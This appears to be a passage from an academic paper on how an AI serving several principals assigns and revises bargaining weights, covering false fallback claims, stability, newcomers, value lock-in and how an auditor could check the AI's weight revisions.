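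The threat to destroy principal 2's property raised principal 1's Nash share from 67 to 81 per cent, but it gains principal 1 nothing under the smallest-revision rule. It makes leaving worse for principal 2 and no better for principal 1, so neither has a new reason to leave. Falsely claiming a fallback of 0.4 also gains principal 1 nothing, because it already gets more than that. But falsely claiming 0.8 would raise its share of the budget to 80 per cent, and each 0.01 it claims above its current payoff gains it another 0.01. With re-derived Nash weights, the same claim would raise its share to 93 per cent, although each further 0.01 claimed would add only about 0.003. An AI that follows the smallest-revision rule therefore has fewer claims to check, but the remaining ones are worth checking carefully.

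**Stability.** Re-deriving the weights keeps a principal from leaving but can make the others fear that principal's success. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, applies a point from conflict theory to bargaining between humans and AI: a party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, so a weakening party may prefer to act early. The same could happen between an AI's principals. When principal 1's offer arrives, principal 2 loses 0.289 if the AI re-derives the weights but only 0.077 if it makes the smallest revision, so principal 2 has much less reason to sabotage the offer in the second case.

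Suppose a third principal joins who values money as principal 1 does and has a fallback of zero. A new Nash bargain gives the three principals 40, 20 and 40 per cent of the budget, so the first two each give up two fifths of their money. If the AI instead keeps the old weights and gives the newcomer the same weight as principal 1, principal 2 keeps its third of the budget and the newcomer's share comes entirely from principal 1. The weights also don't determine how principals 1 and 3 divide the other two thirds. The smallest-revision rule does not help, because a newcomer with a fallback of zero would stay even with a weight of zero.

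Revising the weights on set dates gives newcomers a regular chance to be included. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes a system in which a jury of models, each fitted to one person's preferences, votes on an AI's possible answers. Developers periodically question a new group of people and add models of them to the jury, without retraining the AI. Freedman is concerned about value lock-in, in which an AI keeps enforcing the values of the people who first trained it after society's values have changed. Fixed weights carry this risk, and so does the smallest-revision rule, since people whose views have changed may have no better alternative to leave for.

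A jury has its own weighting problem. In Freedman's test version, every period has the same number of jurors, so the first group's share of the votes falls from all to half to a third as two more groups join, regardless of how many people still hold its views. Freedman also proposes a sliding window that limits the jury to recent groups, and the window's length determines how long past opinions count.

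To check re-derived weights, an auditor needs the fallbacks and feasible options for every decision. With fixed weights, one list of numbers is enough, although the auditor still has to check how the AI measures utility. Under the smallest-revision rule, the current weights depend on past events, so the AI has to record each revision. The auditor can then check, for each revision, whether the principal had the offer it claimed and whether the AI gave it more than was needed to make it stay.
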